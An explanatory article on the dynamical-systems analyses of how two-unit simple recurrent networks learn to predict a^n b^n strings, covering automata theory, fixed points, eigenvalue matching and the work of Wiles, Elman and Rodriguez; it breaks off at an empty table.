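# How simple recurrent networks count a^n b^n: the dynamical-systems analyses

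## The language, the network and the tools of analysis

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries its activations from each step to the next, so its response to an item depends on what came earlier. In the mid-1990s, cognitive scientists began training very small networks of this kind on strings that contain some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, used networks with only two internal units. No finite-state machine can do this task for strings of every length, and these networks had no built-in counter or stack, but some of them handled strings longer than any in their training. In the geometrical explanation that emerged, the pair of activations moves toward one point as the network reads the a's and away from another as it reads the b's, usually jumping from side to side. Following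 this explanation requires a little automata theory, the equations of the network, and some mathematics of repeated maps.

### The language a^n b^n

The language a^n b^n contains every string of n a's followed by exactly n b's, where n is at least 1, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. The number n is the depth of the string. A finite-state machine has a finite set of states, and its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state. It accepts a string if it finishes in one of the states designated as accepting. Its current state is its only memory of the symbols it has read.

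No finite-state machine accepts exactly the strings of a^n b^n. The standard proof, which follows the pattern of the University of Illinois' *Proving Nonregularity*, assumes that such a machine exists and compares its state after reading i a's with its state after reading j a's, where i and j differ. If the two states were the same, reading i b's next would make both runs end in the same state, because the machine's moves depend only on its current state and its input. But a^i b^i belongs to the language and a^j b^i does not, so the machine would have to both accept and reject in that state. The states after i a's and j a's must therefore differ. This holds for every pair of different numbers, so the machine would need a separate state for each i, and therefore infinitely many states.

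A finite-state machine can recognize a^n b^n up to a fixed depth. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, say that a machine needs 22 states to accept only the strings from n = 0 to n = 10. That total consists of eleven states for the number of a's so far, ten for the number of b's still to come, and one dead state for strings that have already gone wrong. For a maximum depth of N, the total is 2N + 2. Such a machine fails at depth N + 1 unless someone adds states, which is why Wiles and colleagues give so much weight to a network's success on strings deeper than those in its training set.

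Adding a stack removes the limit. A pushdown automaton is a finite-state machine with a stack of symbols that can grow to any height, but the machine can read and remove only the top symbol. For a^n b^n, it pushes a symbol for each a, pops one for each b, and accepts if the stack empties exactly when the string ends. The symbols are all alike here, so only the stack's height matters, and a counter can replace the stack. A counter is a whole number that the machine can raise by one, lower by one and compare with zero. *Learning Realtime One-Counter Automata* (2021) defines the configuration of such a machine as a pair, its state and its counter value. On aaabbb, the configurations are (p,0), (p,1), (p,2), (p,3), (q,2), (q,1), (q,0), where p is the state for reading a's and q is the state for reading b's. The machine accepts because it finishes in q with the counter at zero.

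A stack can also preserve the order of different symbols. Merrill's *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) gives palindromes as a language that machines cannot recognize if they have only counters and spend one step on each symbol. Wiles and Elman remark that a^n b^n requires only a counter, not the full power of a stack.

The state of a network with two hidden units is a pair of real numbers between 0 and 1, rather than a whole number that can be raised and lowered. With unlimited precision, the pair can take infinitely many values. A real computer has limited precision, so a network running on one is, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine with an enormous number of states. The computer itself is also a finite-state machine. Wiles and colleagues calculate that a computer with four gigabytes of memory has 2^(2^35) possible states, and they find it more useful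 to think of it as a Turing machine with performance limits.

### The network and its task

The architecture is Elman's simple recurrent network (SRN), in which the hidden units receive the current symbol together with their own previous activations. Bodén (2001), in *A guide to recurrent neural networks and backpropagation*, gives the equations for any number of units. With two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs they come to this:

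```
h1(t) = f( w11·h1(t-1) + w12·h2(t-1) + v1a·A(t) + v1b·B(t) + c1 )
h2(t) = f( w21·h1(t-1) + w22·h2(t-1) + v2a·A(t) + v2b·B(t) + c2 )

oa(t) = f( ua1·h1(t) + ua2·h2(t) + da )
ob(t) = f( ub1·h1(t) + ub2·h2(t) + db )

f(z)  = 1 / (1 + exp(-z))
```

Here h1 and h2 are the hidden activations, and the inputs (A, B) are (1, 0) for a and (0, 1) for b. The outputs oa and ob are the strengths of the predictions that a or b comes next. The logistic function f maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The remaining letters are the sixteen weights and biases that training adjusts.

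Exactly one input is on at any time, so the symbol only determines which constants are added inside f. The first two equations therefore define two maps of the unit square to itself, F_a for the symbol a and F_b for the symbol b, with the same recurrent weights and different constants. When the network reads aaabbb, it applies F_a three times and then F_b three times. The unit square is the network's state space, and a straight line bounds the region where oa exceeds 0.5, because this happens exactly when the weighted sum inside oa is positive. Since the targets for the two outputs are always opposite, the boundary for ob tends to fall in the same place, and the analyses draw a single threshold line between "predict a" and "predict b".

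In the prediction task, the experimenter joins many strings of different depths n into one stream, in random order, and the network has to predict each next symbol. The symbol after an a cannot be predicted reliably, because it may be another a or the first b. After the first b, the rest of the string is determined, as is the a that begins the next string. In the stream aaaaabbbbbaabb, for example, the first b is unpredictable, but the next four b's and the a that follows them are predictable. Rodriguez's technical report *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995) applies a cut-off of 0.5 to the outputs and counts a string as correct if the network predicts b after every b except the last, and after the last b predicts the a that marks the end of the string and begins the next one. A network "reaches depth 16" if it does this for every n from 1 to 16.

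The all-or-nothing scoring matters because a network that merely repeats its input as its prediction, without counting, gets nine of the ten scored predictions right on a string of depth 10 and fails only on the last b. Wiles and colleagues distinguish the prediction task from recognition, where the learner has to classify a string as belonging to the language or not. A network trained on prediction receives only legal strings, and its score does not directly test how it would handle aabbb.

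Training compares the outputs with the symbol that came next and shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. This is difficult because the hidden state after the last b depends on the weights many times over, once for each symbol since the string began. Backpropagation through time (BPTT) deals with this by unfolding the network. It copies the recurrent network once for each of a chosen number of past steps, treats the copies as successive layers of a feedforward network, and sends the error back through them. The copies share one set of weights, so the method adds up the changes from all the layers and applies the total. The University of Alicante's *Backpropagation through time* traces the idea to Werbos's 1974 dissertation and a 1986 chapter by Rumelhart and colleagues. According to Bodén, Elman's original experiments used a truncated form that treated the previous hidden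 activations as just another input and sent the error no further back.

In the early 1990s, researchers usually analysed a trained recurrent network by extracting a finite automaton from it. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues divided each hidden unit's range into equal parts and treated the resulting cells of the state space as states. They recorded which cell each symbol led to, then reduced the result to the smallest equivalent finite-state machine. Watrous and Kuhn (1991) also had an extraction method in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. In *Learning to predict a context-free language*, Bodén, Wiles and colleagues later described finite-state automata as the common way of understanding such networks. However, no finite-state machine captures a^n b^n for every n, and researchers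 who trained networks on this language analysed the maps F_a and F_b instead.

### One unit, four settings

Wiles and Elman approached the two-unit network through a simpler one, with a single hidden unit connected to itself. During an unbroken run of one symbol the input is constant, so everything except the unit's own last activation folds into one number, and the unit repeats the map

```
f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(w·x + b)))
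```

where w is the self-weight and b the bias with the input's contribution included (it has nothing to do with the symbol b). A fixed point is a value of x that the map leaves unchanged, f(x) = x.

The activation's behavior near a fixed point depends on the slope of f there, which is w·x(1 - x). Let s be the absolute value of this slope. If the activation starts a small distance d from the fixed point, its distance is roughly s·d after one step and s^k·d after k steps. The fixed point is therefore an attractor if s is less than 1, because the distance shrinks, and a repeller if s is greater than 1, because it grows. If the slope is negative, the activation also switches to the opposite side of the fixed point at each step.

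Setting b = -w/2 puts a fixed point at 0.5 for any self-weight w, and the slope there is w/4. The table shows four such settings, with the unit starting at 0.6 in each.

| w | b | Slope at 0.5 | Next five activations | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | -5 | 2.5 | 0.731, 0.910, 0.984, 0.992, 0.993 | leaves 0.5 for an attractor |
| -3 | 1.5 | -0.75 | 0.426, 0.556, 0.458, 0.531, 0.477 | damped oscillation |
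| -4 | 2 | -1 | 0.401, 0.597, 0.404, 0.595, 0.406 | the border |
| -10 | 5 | -2.5 | 0.269, 0.910, 0.016, 0.992, 0.007 | growing oscillation |

Wiles and Elman give the example w = 10, b = -5, which has three fixed points, near 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. The middle one is a repeller. The slope at the outer two is only about 0.07, so both attract strongly. An activation that starts above 0.5 moves to the upper attractor, and one that starts below 0.5 moves to the lower, without crossing 0.5.

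With a negative self-weight, the curve of f slopes downwards and meets the line f(x) = x only once, so 0.5 is the only fixed point left. At w = -3, the activation's successive distances from that point are 0.1, 0.074, 0.056, 0.042, 0.031 and 0.023, each about three-quarters of the one before. Anyone who knew the starting point could work out from the distance how many steps had passed. But the distance shrinks quickly. After twenty steps the activation is only about 0.0003 from the fixed point, and telling the twentieth step from the twenty-second takes a finer measurement than telling the second from the fourth.

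At w = -10 the oscillation grows instead, until the activation alternates between 0.993 and 0.007. This is a two-step cycle, in which each value maps to the other. Each is therefore a fixed point of the map applied twice, but not of the map itself. The two values are the attractors of the first setting. Reversing the signs of w and b turns f(x) into 1 - f(x), so the map now swaps them. The closer the activation starts to the repeller, the more steps it takes to move away. It takes two steps to get more than 0.25 away from a starting distance of 0.1, four from 0.01 and seven from 0.001.

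The remaining setting, w = -4, lies on the border between shrinking and growing oscillations. A slope of -1 sends a small displacement to the other side of the fixed point at almost the same size, and it shrinks only because f is curved. After a hundred steps the activation is still about 0.05 from the fixed point, half its starting distance. If w goes slightly below -4, with b still equal to -w/2, the attractor becomes a repeller with a small, attracting two-step cycle around it. A change of this sort in a map's behaviour as its parameters pass some value is called a bifurcation. This type is the flip bifurcation, which MathWorld's *Flip Bifurcation* defines by the slope of -1. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia add that it has no counterpart in a continuous-time system with one variable. That makes sense, since a point that moves smoothly along a line cannot get to the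 other side of a fixed point without passing through it. The pairs of w and b that give a slope of exactly -1 form a curve, the bifurcation border.

Bodén and colleagues sort the single unit's behaviour into four cases. The table shows three of them and the boundary between two of the cases. It omits the case where the self-weight is positive and the slope is below 1, such as w = 2, b = -1. In that case the unit has one attractor and approaches it from one side.

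The input shifts b, so it can change whether a unit's fixed point attracts or repels. For example, a unit with self-weight w = -6 and b = 3 under one symbol has a fixed point at 0.5, where the slope is -1.5, so the point repels. If the other symbol adds 4 to b without changing w, the fixed point moves to about 0.86, where the slope is about -0.7, so the point attracts. A single set of recurrent weights can therefore give F_a an attractor and F_b a repeller.

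The product w·x(1 - x) also matters in training. In Bodén's equation for BPTT, each step back through a self-connected unit multiplies the error by this product, where w is the unit's self-weight and x is its activation. Near a fixed point, the product is again the slope. Over eight steps, a slope of -0.75 reduces the error signal to about a tenth of its size, and a slope of -2.5 multiplies it by about 1,500.

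### Two units together

With two connected units, a displacement from a fixed point has two components, and a table of four slopes, the Jacobian matrix, takes the place of the single slope. At a fixed point (h1, h2) it is

```
J = | w11·h1(1-h1)   w12·h1(1-h1) |
    | w21·h2(1-h2)   w22·h2(1-h2) |
```

Each entry of the Jacobian gives the change in one unit's next activation for a small change in the present activation of that unit or another. F_a and F_b share the weights in this matrix, but they have different fixed points, so their Jacobians at those points differ. The fixed points have no simple formula. Wiles and colleagues describe estimating a fixed point by running the map, then refining the estimate with a standard root-finding technique such as Newton's method.

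In general a small displacement changes both length and direction from one step to the next. Along certain directions, the eigenvectors of J, it changes only in length or flips to the opposite side, and the factor that multiplies it is the eigenvalue for that direction. The two eigenvalues are the solutions λ of

```
λ² - (J11 + J22)·λ + (J11·J22 - J12·J21) = 0
```

and when they are real numbers, each does the work that the slope did for a single unit. If both are smaller than 1 in absolute value the fixed point is an attractor, and if both are larger it is a repeller. If one is smaller and the other larger, it is a saddle point, which draws states in along one direction and pushes them out along the other. Suppose the eigenvalues are 0.5 and -1.5, and the state starts 0.08 away along the first direction and 0.01 away along the second. Three steps later the first displacement has shrunk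 to 0.01, while the second has grown to about 0.034 and lies on the other side. The state comes in along one line and leaves, oscillating, along another.

The papers on a^n b^n do not always distinguish saddles from repelling points. Rodriguez's report counts a saddle as a kind of repelling point, and Wiles and colleagues call the fixed point of F_b in one trained network repelling, although its eigenvalues of -1.36 and -0.349 make it a saddle. When these authors call a point a repeller, they are generally referring to its expanding direction.

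## The 1995 network that oscillated instead of counting

Wiles and Elman began by asking what sort of computer the brain might be. The usual scale for comparing computers is the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of machine that can process them. Finite-state machines are at the bottom, and pushdown automata, which handle context-free languages, are one level up. Wiles and Elman doubted that a brain would fit neatly on this scale, and they turned to recurrent networks as a different kind of computer that they could analyze. Other researchers had measured what such networks could learn or proved what they could compute in principle, but few had looked closely at how a trained network did its task. Elman's 1991 network had processed nested clauses to a limited depth, but he and Wiles considered the analysis of it only suggestive.

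Wiles and Elman planned to train a network on a task with a known solution in automata theory, then check whether the network had learned that solution. Work by Giles and colleagues had suggested that networks trained on finite-state languages roughly reproduce the states of the corresponding machine. Wiles and Elman chose a^n b^n, for which the textbook solution is a counter.

### Training and results

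The training set contained 356 strings, 2,298 symbols in all, with n from 1 to 11. Most were short. The average n was about 3.2, with 129 strings at n = 1 and only 7 at n = 11. Wiles and Elman trained 20 networks, each with two hidden units and different random starting weights, for 3 million inputs, the equivalent of about 1,300 passes through the set.

Training used backpropagation through time (BPTT) over eight steps. In a string of depth 11, eight steps back from the last b is still among the b's, so the error at the end of the string never reached the a's. A network could therefore learn only from shorter strings how to use the a's to prepare for the end of a string.

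Wiles and Elman tested the networks on every depth from 1 to 30, at three stages of training.

| Inputs so far | Networks that tracked the depth | The other networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | nine to depth 7, one to depth 11 | any number of a's, then any number of b's |
| 2 million | four to depth 12, one to depth 18 | any number of a's, then any number of b's |
| 3 million | none beyond depth 11 | many had gone back to any a's, then any b's |

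A network that has learned "any a's, then any b's" predicts that the next symbol will be the same as the current one. Training can settle on this solution because it gives the right next symbol 69% of the time on this training set.

Between the first and second tests, the number of networks that tracked the depth roughly halved, while the best depth rose from 11 to 18. By the third test, every network that had generalized had lost its solution. Later studies traced this instability to the training method. Further groups of 20 networks gave similar figures, again with at least one network reaching a depth of about 18. Wiles and Elman analysed a network of this kind.

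Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Wiles and Elman say in the abstract that the training strings went up to n = 12, but in the body they say n = 11, as do Wiles and colleagues in their later chapter. Four networks reached depth 12, which is one level beyond their training if the limit was 11, but no generalization at all if it was 12. Wiles and Elman give the best depth as 18 in the abstract and the results, but in the discussion they say the network generalizes "easily" to 21, and they do not explain the change. Wiles and colleagues give 18 in the later chapter, but they also say that "many" networks reached 12 and 13, while the original results list four at 12. On any of these figures, at least one network correctly predicted strings six levels deeper than any in its training.

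### Two units that take turns

Wiles and Elman expected to find a counter, a hidden unit whose activation would rise or fall steadily with each a, so that its value after the last a would encode n. When they plotted the activations, they found both hidden units oscillating, out of step with each other. They took this as evidence against the counter hypothesis and looked for another explanation.

They found it by analyzing the single self-connected unit of the previous section, whose activation can oscillate towards a fixed point or away from it. If one such unit oscillates towards its fixed point while the network reads a's, the number of a's determines how close it gets. At the first b, its activation sets the starting point of a second unit, which oscillates away from its own fixed point. The closer the second unit starts to its fixed point, the more steps it needs to move away, so a longer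 run of a's leads to a longer run of b's.

For this to work, the threshold line has to lie across the outward path where the state crosses it on the last b. Each unit also has to avoid interfering while the other is working. A logistic unit can do this because its curve is nearly flat when its total input is strongly positive or strongly negative. If the working unit pushes the other into the flat part of the curve, the idle unit's activation stays near 0 or 1 and hardly responds to changes in its input. Wiles and Elman plotted the activation functions of their trained units and found this arrangement. Each unit responded during only one of the two symbols and shut the other off while it was active.

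Wiles and colleagues later published the coordinates of a network with the same kind of solution while it read a string of depth 8. The fixed point of F_a is at (0.44, 0.03) and that of F_b is at (0.05, 0.41). A logistic unit's sensitivity to its input is x(1 - x), where x is its activation. During the a's this is about 0.246 for the first unit and 0.029 for the second, so the first is more than eight times as sensitive. During the b's the second unit is about five times as sensitive as the first. The units' roles are not always this separate. In *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language*, Rodriguez found that his best network moved outward on the b's in a direction that involved both units.

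Wiles and Elman compared the mechanism to a spring that one unit winds up during the a's and the other unwinds for the same number of steps during the b's. The comparison fits the timing but not the sizes, because a spring gets tighter with every turn while the network's displacement from its fixed point shrinks with every a. The longest strings therefore begin their b's from the smallest displacements, and tiny differences between those displacements must lead to crossings on different steps. The displacement must also grow during the b's at a rate that matches how fast it shrank during the a's, a condition that Rodriguez worked out.

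Wiles and Elman extended the network to depth 85 by making further small adjustments to the recurrent weights by hand. They do not report which weights they changed or by how much. A finite-state machine that accepts only the strings up to that depth needs 172 states, while the adjusted network still had two hidden units and the same number of weights. Training did not find those weights, so the result shows what the architecture can do but is little evidence of what BPTT can train it to do.

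### Reading the count from the state

Wiles and Elman concluded that the mechanism has some but not all of the properties of a counter. They found that it lacks a readable total, since there is no way to tell the exact count from the internal state during the a's. They compared the network to a child on a swing, because a snapshot of the child does not show how many times the swing has gone back and forth.

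This claim is too strong, and their own results count against it. A network that predicts every string up to depth 18 must be in a different state after each number of a's from 1 to 18, by the same argument that rules out a finite-state machine for the whole language.

Wiles and Elman also grant that once the b's have begun, an observer can tell how many more to expect. But the state after the first b is just F_b applied to the state after the last a. An observer who has the network's weights can therefore take the state at any point during the a's, apply F_b until the state crosses the threshold line, and count the steps. Up to the depth the network reaches, this gives the number of a's so far.

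The displacement from the fixed point of F_a gives the number more directly, as it did for the single unit. If λ is the eigenvalue along the direction in which the state closes in most slowly, and the displacement was d(0) before the first a and is d(n) after n of them, then

```
d(n) ≈ λ^n · d(0)

n ≈ log( |d(n)| / |d(0)| ) / log |λ|
```

Rodriguez gives λ = -0.637 for a network that Wiles trained, which reached depth 25. The table shows what this value implies if the state starts 0.3 away from the fixed point. The calculation leaves out the curvature of the map and the second, faster direction.

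| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | -0.191 | 0.122 | -0.078 | 0.049 | -0.031 | 0.020 | 0.0013 | 0.0005 |

The displacement is different for every n. Its sign shows whether n is odd or even, and its size gives n. For example, a displacement of 0.020 is one-fifteenth of the starting value, which gives n = 6 by the second formula.

The observer needs enough precision to tell the displacements apart. Rounded to three decimal places, they are all different up to n = 13, but n = 14 gives 0.001, the same as n = 12. Every three additional decimal places extend the range by about fifteen a's. The observer also needs to know roughly where the run of a's began, because the network carries its state over from the previous string. With this value of λ, if every run begins on the same side of the fixed point, the starting displacement can vary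 by a factor of almost 2.5 before two different counts can produce the same state.

The swing analogy does not support the claim either. An unpushed swing loses height at a regular rate, so someone who knew its starting and current heights could estimate how many times it had swung. The snapshot is uninformative because it shows the child's position but not the speed. The network's two activations are its whole state, so a snapshot of them omits nothing comparable to speed.

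Wiles and Elman are right that the count is not laid out in order. Sorted by displacement, the states after one to eight a's come in the order 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 6, 4, 2. Separating runs of more than four a's from shorter ones therefore takes two cut-offs, one on each side of the fixed point. A plot of one unit's activation would not show a line that climbs with n.

### Whether the network has a counter

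In automata theory, a counter is a whole number that changes in fixed steps. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) proves that a linear recurrent network can track balanced brackets only if its recurrent weight is exactly 1, which carries the old total over unchanged. The 1995 network has something like a check for zero in its threshold line, but each *a* multiplies a displacement instead of adding a fixed step to a whole number.

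By this standard, the mechanism that Wiles and Elman were looking for would not have been a counter either. A logistic activation cannot go above 1, so a unit that rose with every a would have to rise by smaller and smaller amounts, and eventually its values would be too close together to tell apart. Rodriguez describes a monotonic network of this kind that seems to count the a's along one axis of the state space and the b's along the other, as intuition suggests, but it reached only depth 8. Tonkes, Blair and Wiles, in *Inductive Bias in Context-Free Language Learning*, later used a different training method to obtain monotonic networks that reached much greater depths. Both the monotonic and oscillating networks store the number as a distance that shrinks with each a, though in the oscillating network the state also changes sides.

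Wiles and Elman's test for a counter was whether a unit's activation changed steadily with the number of a's and ended at a value that encoded n. Neither of their two units passes this test, but the distance from the fixed point of F_a does. It shrinks with every a, and its final value determines how many b's the network predicts. The network therefore keeps count, although "without a counter" is accurate in the sense that it has no register and no unit whose activation rises step by step.

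The researchers' wording moved in this direction over the next few years, but the mechanism they described stayed the same. In October 1995 Rodriguez still called it neither a stack nor a counter, although he thought it did equivalent work. He also noted that a pushdown automaton keeps its control states separate from its stack, whereas the network has to use the same two activations for both. Rodriguez and Wiles (1997), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, described the earlier work as showing that a network can process a simple context-free language by counting. Hölldobler, Kalinke and Lehmann (1997), in *Designing a Counter*, reused most of the 1995 paper's subtitle and dropped the "without".

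In 1999 Wiles and Elman published a longer analysis with Rodriguez, describing the network in the title as one that "learns to count". *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* summarizes that analysis as showing a network that counts up and down. In *Watching the Transients*, Rodriguez and Elman (1999) used the term "limited counter", which is probably the most accurate of these labels.

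In *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, Joulin and Mikolov (2015) wrote that the 1995 model does not truly learn to count and relies mostly on memorizing its training patterns. They trained ordinary recurrent networks with 40 to 500 hidden units on depths below 20 and tested them up to 60. The networks predicted a quarter of the depths correctly, all within the training range. This is good evidence about those networks, but it does not show how the best 1995 network worked. That network succeeded on strings of depth 13 to 18 without having seen any in training, so it could not have done so by memorizing training strings.

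The objection applies better to the typical network of 1995. After 2 million inputs, about fifteen of the twenty networks were only repeating their input, and four had reached only depth 12.

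## Rodriguez's analysis: matched contraction and expansion

The mechanism Wiles and Elman found requires the state to move outward during the b's at the same rate as it moved inward during the a's. Paul Rodriguez, of the University of California, San Diego, measured both rates in trained networks, first in the October 1995 report *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* and then, with Wiles and Elman, in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (1999).

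Rodriguez used the same architecture and task as before. The training strings went up to n = 11, with ten times as many of the shortest as of the longest. He trained each network to its best performance, so the later loss of the solution that Wiles and Elman had seen did not affect his results. He described two networks in detail. One reached depth 8, short of its longest training strings, and the other reached depth 16, five levels beyond them.

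### Holding the input constant

During a run of one symbol, the same map updates the hidden state at every step. Rodriguez therefore drew two diagrams of the unit square, one for F_a and one for F_b. He filled each with arrows pointing from a state towards the next one and added the threshold line. He then traced individual strings across the diagrams, starting from the state the network was in after one or two short strings.

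The diagrams are qualitative, so to get numbers Rodriguez linearized each map around a fixed point, using the Jacobian as described earlier. He then compared the eigenvalue of largest absolute value for F_a with that for F_b. He ignored each map's smaller eigenvalue because displacements along its direction die out too quickly to affect the path much.

### A network that moved in one direction

The network that reached depth 8 is the monotonic one mentioned earlier. Its threshold line is nearly vertical, with "predict a" on the left and "predict b" on the right. F_a has an attractor near (0, 0.35), and while the network reads a's, the second unit's activation falls towards 0.35 in smaller and smaller steps. The first b moves the state to the right of the line. Each further b lowers the first unit's activation, because F_b has an attractor near (0, 1), to the left of the line. On the last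 b the state crosses the line and ends close to where it was when the string began.

This works up to n = 8. On the string a^9 b^9 the state crosses the line on the eighth b, one step early. Rodriguez suggested that the step sizes in the two halves did not match.

The eigenvalues support this. The largest eigenvalue at the attractor of F_a is 0.408, so each a reduces the state's distance from the attractor to about two-fifths of what it was. The second unit's activation cannot exceed 1, so it starts at most 0.65 above the attractor. By the linear estimate, the distance is then at most 0.0005 after eight a's and 0.0002 after nine. F_b therefore starts from almost the same state in both cases, and it would have to magnify the difference to produce eight b's from one and nine from the other.

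In this network F_b has no repelling fixed point, so Rodriguez linearized it at the point where the state changes least from one step to the next, and described the result as a rough comparison. The eigenvalue there is 0.832, which means that F_b draws nearby states closer together instead of spreading them apart. Sussillo and Barak (2012) later generalized this kind of analysis. They showed that a linear approximation can also be valid around "slow points", where the state moves only a little, and gave an optimization technique for finding them.

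The lack of a repeller also limits how high the network can count. As the run of a's gets longer, the state after the last a approaches the attractor of F_a. F_b takes a fixed number of steps to reach the threshold line from that attractor, so every sufficiently long run of a's leads to the same number of b's.

### A network that oscillated

In the network that reached depth 16, F_a has an attractor near (0, 0.85). When Rodriguez ran F_b repeatedly on a computer, the state ended up alternating between two points. Neither was the point near (0.4, 0.8) where the arrows for F_b seem to show another attractor.

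The arrows are misleading because the largest eigenvalue at this fixed point is negative, at -1.455. A state at a small distance d on one side of the fixed point moves to a distance 1.455d on the other. The arrow from the old state to the new one therefore starts by pointing at the fixed point, even though the new state is further away. Rodriguez avoided this problem by plotting F_b applied twice. Two steps multiply the displacement by (-1.455)², or about 2.12, and return the state to its original side, so the arrows point outwards and show that the point near (0.4, 0.8) is a repeller. The doubled map also has two other fixed points, near (0, 0.4) and (1, 1). Under F_b itself, the state alternates between them, which is the two-step cycle found in the computer runs.

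As in the network of Wiles and Elman, the state approaches the attractor during the a's and moves away from the repeller during the b's. The step sizes in the two halves have to correspond, and so do the sides on which the state lies. Rodriguez observed that if the last a leaves the state slightly above the attractor, the first b has to put it slightly above the repeller, and likewise below. He called such a matched pair of paths "coordinated trajectories".

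Because the sides correspond, one straight threshold line is enough even though the state oscillates. The line can detect the state on only one side of the repeller, so the state has to finish on the same side for every n. The displacement changes sides n times during the a's and another n - 1 times during the b's after the first. The total, 2n - 1, is always odd, so the final side doesn't depend on n.

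### Matching the rates

Rodriguez added two more networks to the comparison, with the same architecture but different combinations of starting weights, training set and learning rate. One was monotonic, and the other was the oscillating network trained by Wiles that reached depth 25. The last column of the table gives the product of the two eigenvalues in each row.

| Network | Depth reached | Largest eigenvalue, F_a | Largest eigenvalue, F_b | Product |
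|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic, no repeller | 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| Oscillating | 16 | -0.7095 | -1.455 | 1.03 |
| Monotonic, with a repeller | 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| Oscillating, trained by Wiles | 25 | -0.637 | -1.536 | 0.98 |

In the two networks that generalized, the product of the F_a and F_b eigenvalues is close to 1. Rodriguez made this his first criterion, writing that the rate of contraction around the attractor of F_a and the rate of expansion around the saddle point of F_b should be "inversely proportional". Inverse proportionality alone barely constrains a single pair of numbers, but his table lists the reciprocal of each F_a eigenvalue beside the F_b eigenvalue, so he meant that each should be the reciprocal of the other.

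A short calculation shows why. Write λa and λb for the two eigenvalues and d(0) for the displacement from the attractor before the first a. Suppose the first b carries the displacement across to the repeller and multiplies it by some constant c. After n a's and n b's, the displacement from the repeller is

```
u(n) = λb^(n-1) · c · λa^n · d(0)
     = (λa·λb)^n · c · d(0) / λb
```

If λa·λb = 1, the depth n drops out of the second line, so every string finishes at the same place and a threshold line that works for one depth works for all. If the product differs from 1, the finishing place shifts as n grows, and at some depth it ends up on the wrong side of the threshold.

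Matching expansion to contraction matters more than contracting slowly. In Wiles's network, 25 a's shrink the displacement to about a hundred-thousandth of its starting size, while in the first monotonic network eight a's shrink it to just under a thousandth. The displacement left on the longest strings was much smaller in Wiles's network, but the expansion under its F_b undid the contraction under its F_a.

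Four networks are weak evidence for the criterion. Both networks that failed were monotonic and both that succeeded oscillated, so the table cannot separate the effect of matched rates from the effect of oscillation. But Tonkes and colleagues later trained monotonic networks to much greater depths, which shows that moving in one direction does not by itself prevent deep counting.

### Lining up the two fixed points

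The calculation assumed that the first b transfers the displacement cleanly. The simplest counters don't need this transfer. Rodriguez and Wiles give a one-dimensional example in which each a takes a value z to 0.5z + 0.5 and each b takes it to 2z - 1. (Their printed formula for b subtracts 0.5, but the values they list require subtracting 1.) Starting from 0, the string aaabbb gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.75, 0.5, 0. Both maps have their fixed point at z = 1, so the b's double the same distance that the a's halved.

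In the trained networks, the fixed points of F_a and F_b are far apart, so the first b has to move the state a long way across the square and still place it at a distance from the repeller that depends only on n. The repeller is a saddle point, and its attracting, or stable, direction helps with this. If the attractor of F_a lies on the line through the saddle in the stable direction, F_b moves the attractor's position towards the saddle. The small displacement left by the a's remains, and F_b can expand the part of it along the repelling, or unstable, direction.

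Rodriguez's second criterion, in addition to matched rates, is that the attractor of F_a must lie on the stable eigenvector of the saddle point of F_b. In his depth-16 network, the stable line meets the left edge of the square near (0, 0.85), almost exactly at the attractor of F_a. The unstable line meets the same edge near (0, 0.65).

To see what goes wrong if only the first criterion holds, suppose that the attractor misses the stable line. The first b then adds a constant error e to the displacement, whatever the number of a's:

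```
u(n) = λb^(n-1) · ( e + c · λa^n · d(0) )
```

The part that carries the count shrinks with every a, but the error e does not, and F_b expands both at the same rate. The table shows the effect for a network with perfectly matched rates (λa = -0.7 and λb = -1/0.7), a starting displacement of 0.3, c = 1, e = 0.01 and a threshold 0.15 from the saddle on the side where the strings finish. If e were zero, the final displacement would have a size of 0.21 for every n.

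| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of displacement after n b's | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.190 | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.269 | 0.125 | 0.331 |
| Number of b's the network expects | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The network counts correctly to depth 6. After seven a's, the state falls short of the threshold on the seventh b, swings to the other side on the eighth and crosses the threshold only on the ninth. After eight a's, it is already past the threshold on the sixth b. Both errors are two steps because the state is on the threshold's side only every second step. Errors alternate between late and early because the count's part of the displacement changes sign with each a, while e keeps its sign. From thirteen a's onwards, e dominates, and the network predicts ten b's regardless of the number of a's.

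Bodén and colleagues saw the same alternation when they slightly changed the weight from the first hidden unit to the second in a trained network. Increasing it made the oscillations smaller on strings of odd depth and larger on strings of even depth, and decreasing it did the opposite. That weight is largely responsible for the transition from the a's to the b's, which the second criterion governs.

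### One string through a network

The network in Wiles and colleagues' 2001 chapter allows a numerical example with a single string, a^8 b^8. Its attractor, at (0.44, 0.03), has eigenvalues of -0.775 and -0.395, and its saddle point, at (0.05, 0.41), has eigenvalues of -1.36 and -0.349. The product of the eigenvalues that are largest in absolute value at each point is 1.05.

During the a's, the component along the faster direction soon becomes negligible, since 0.395⁸ is less than 0.001. The first b moves the state from the lower part of the square to near the saddle, and the eighth b moves it into the "predict a" region.

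The table gives the linear estimate of the displacement along the counting direction at each step. The displacement is set to 1 before the first a in the first row and after the first b in the second row.

| Symbol | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
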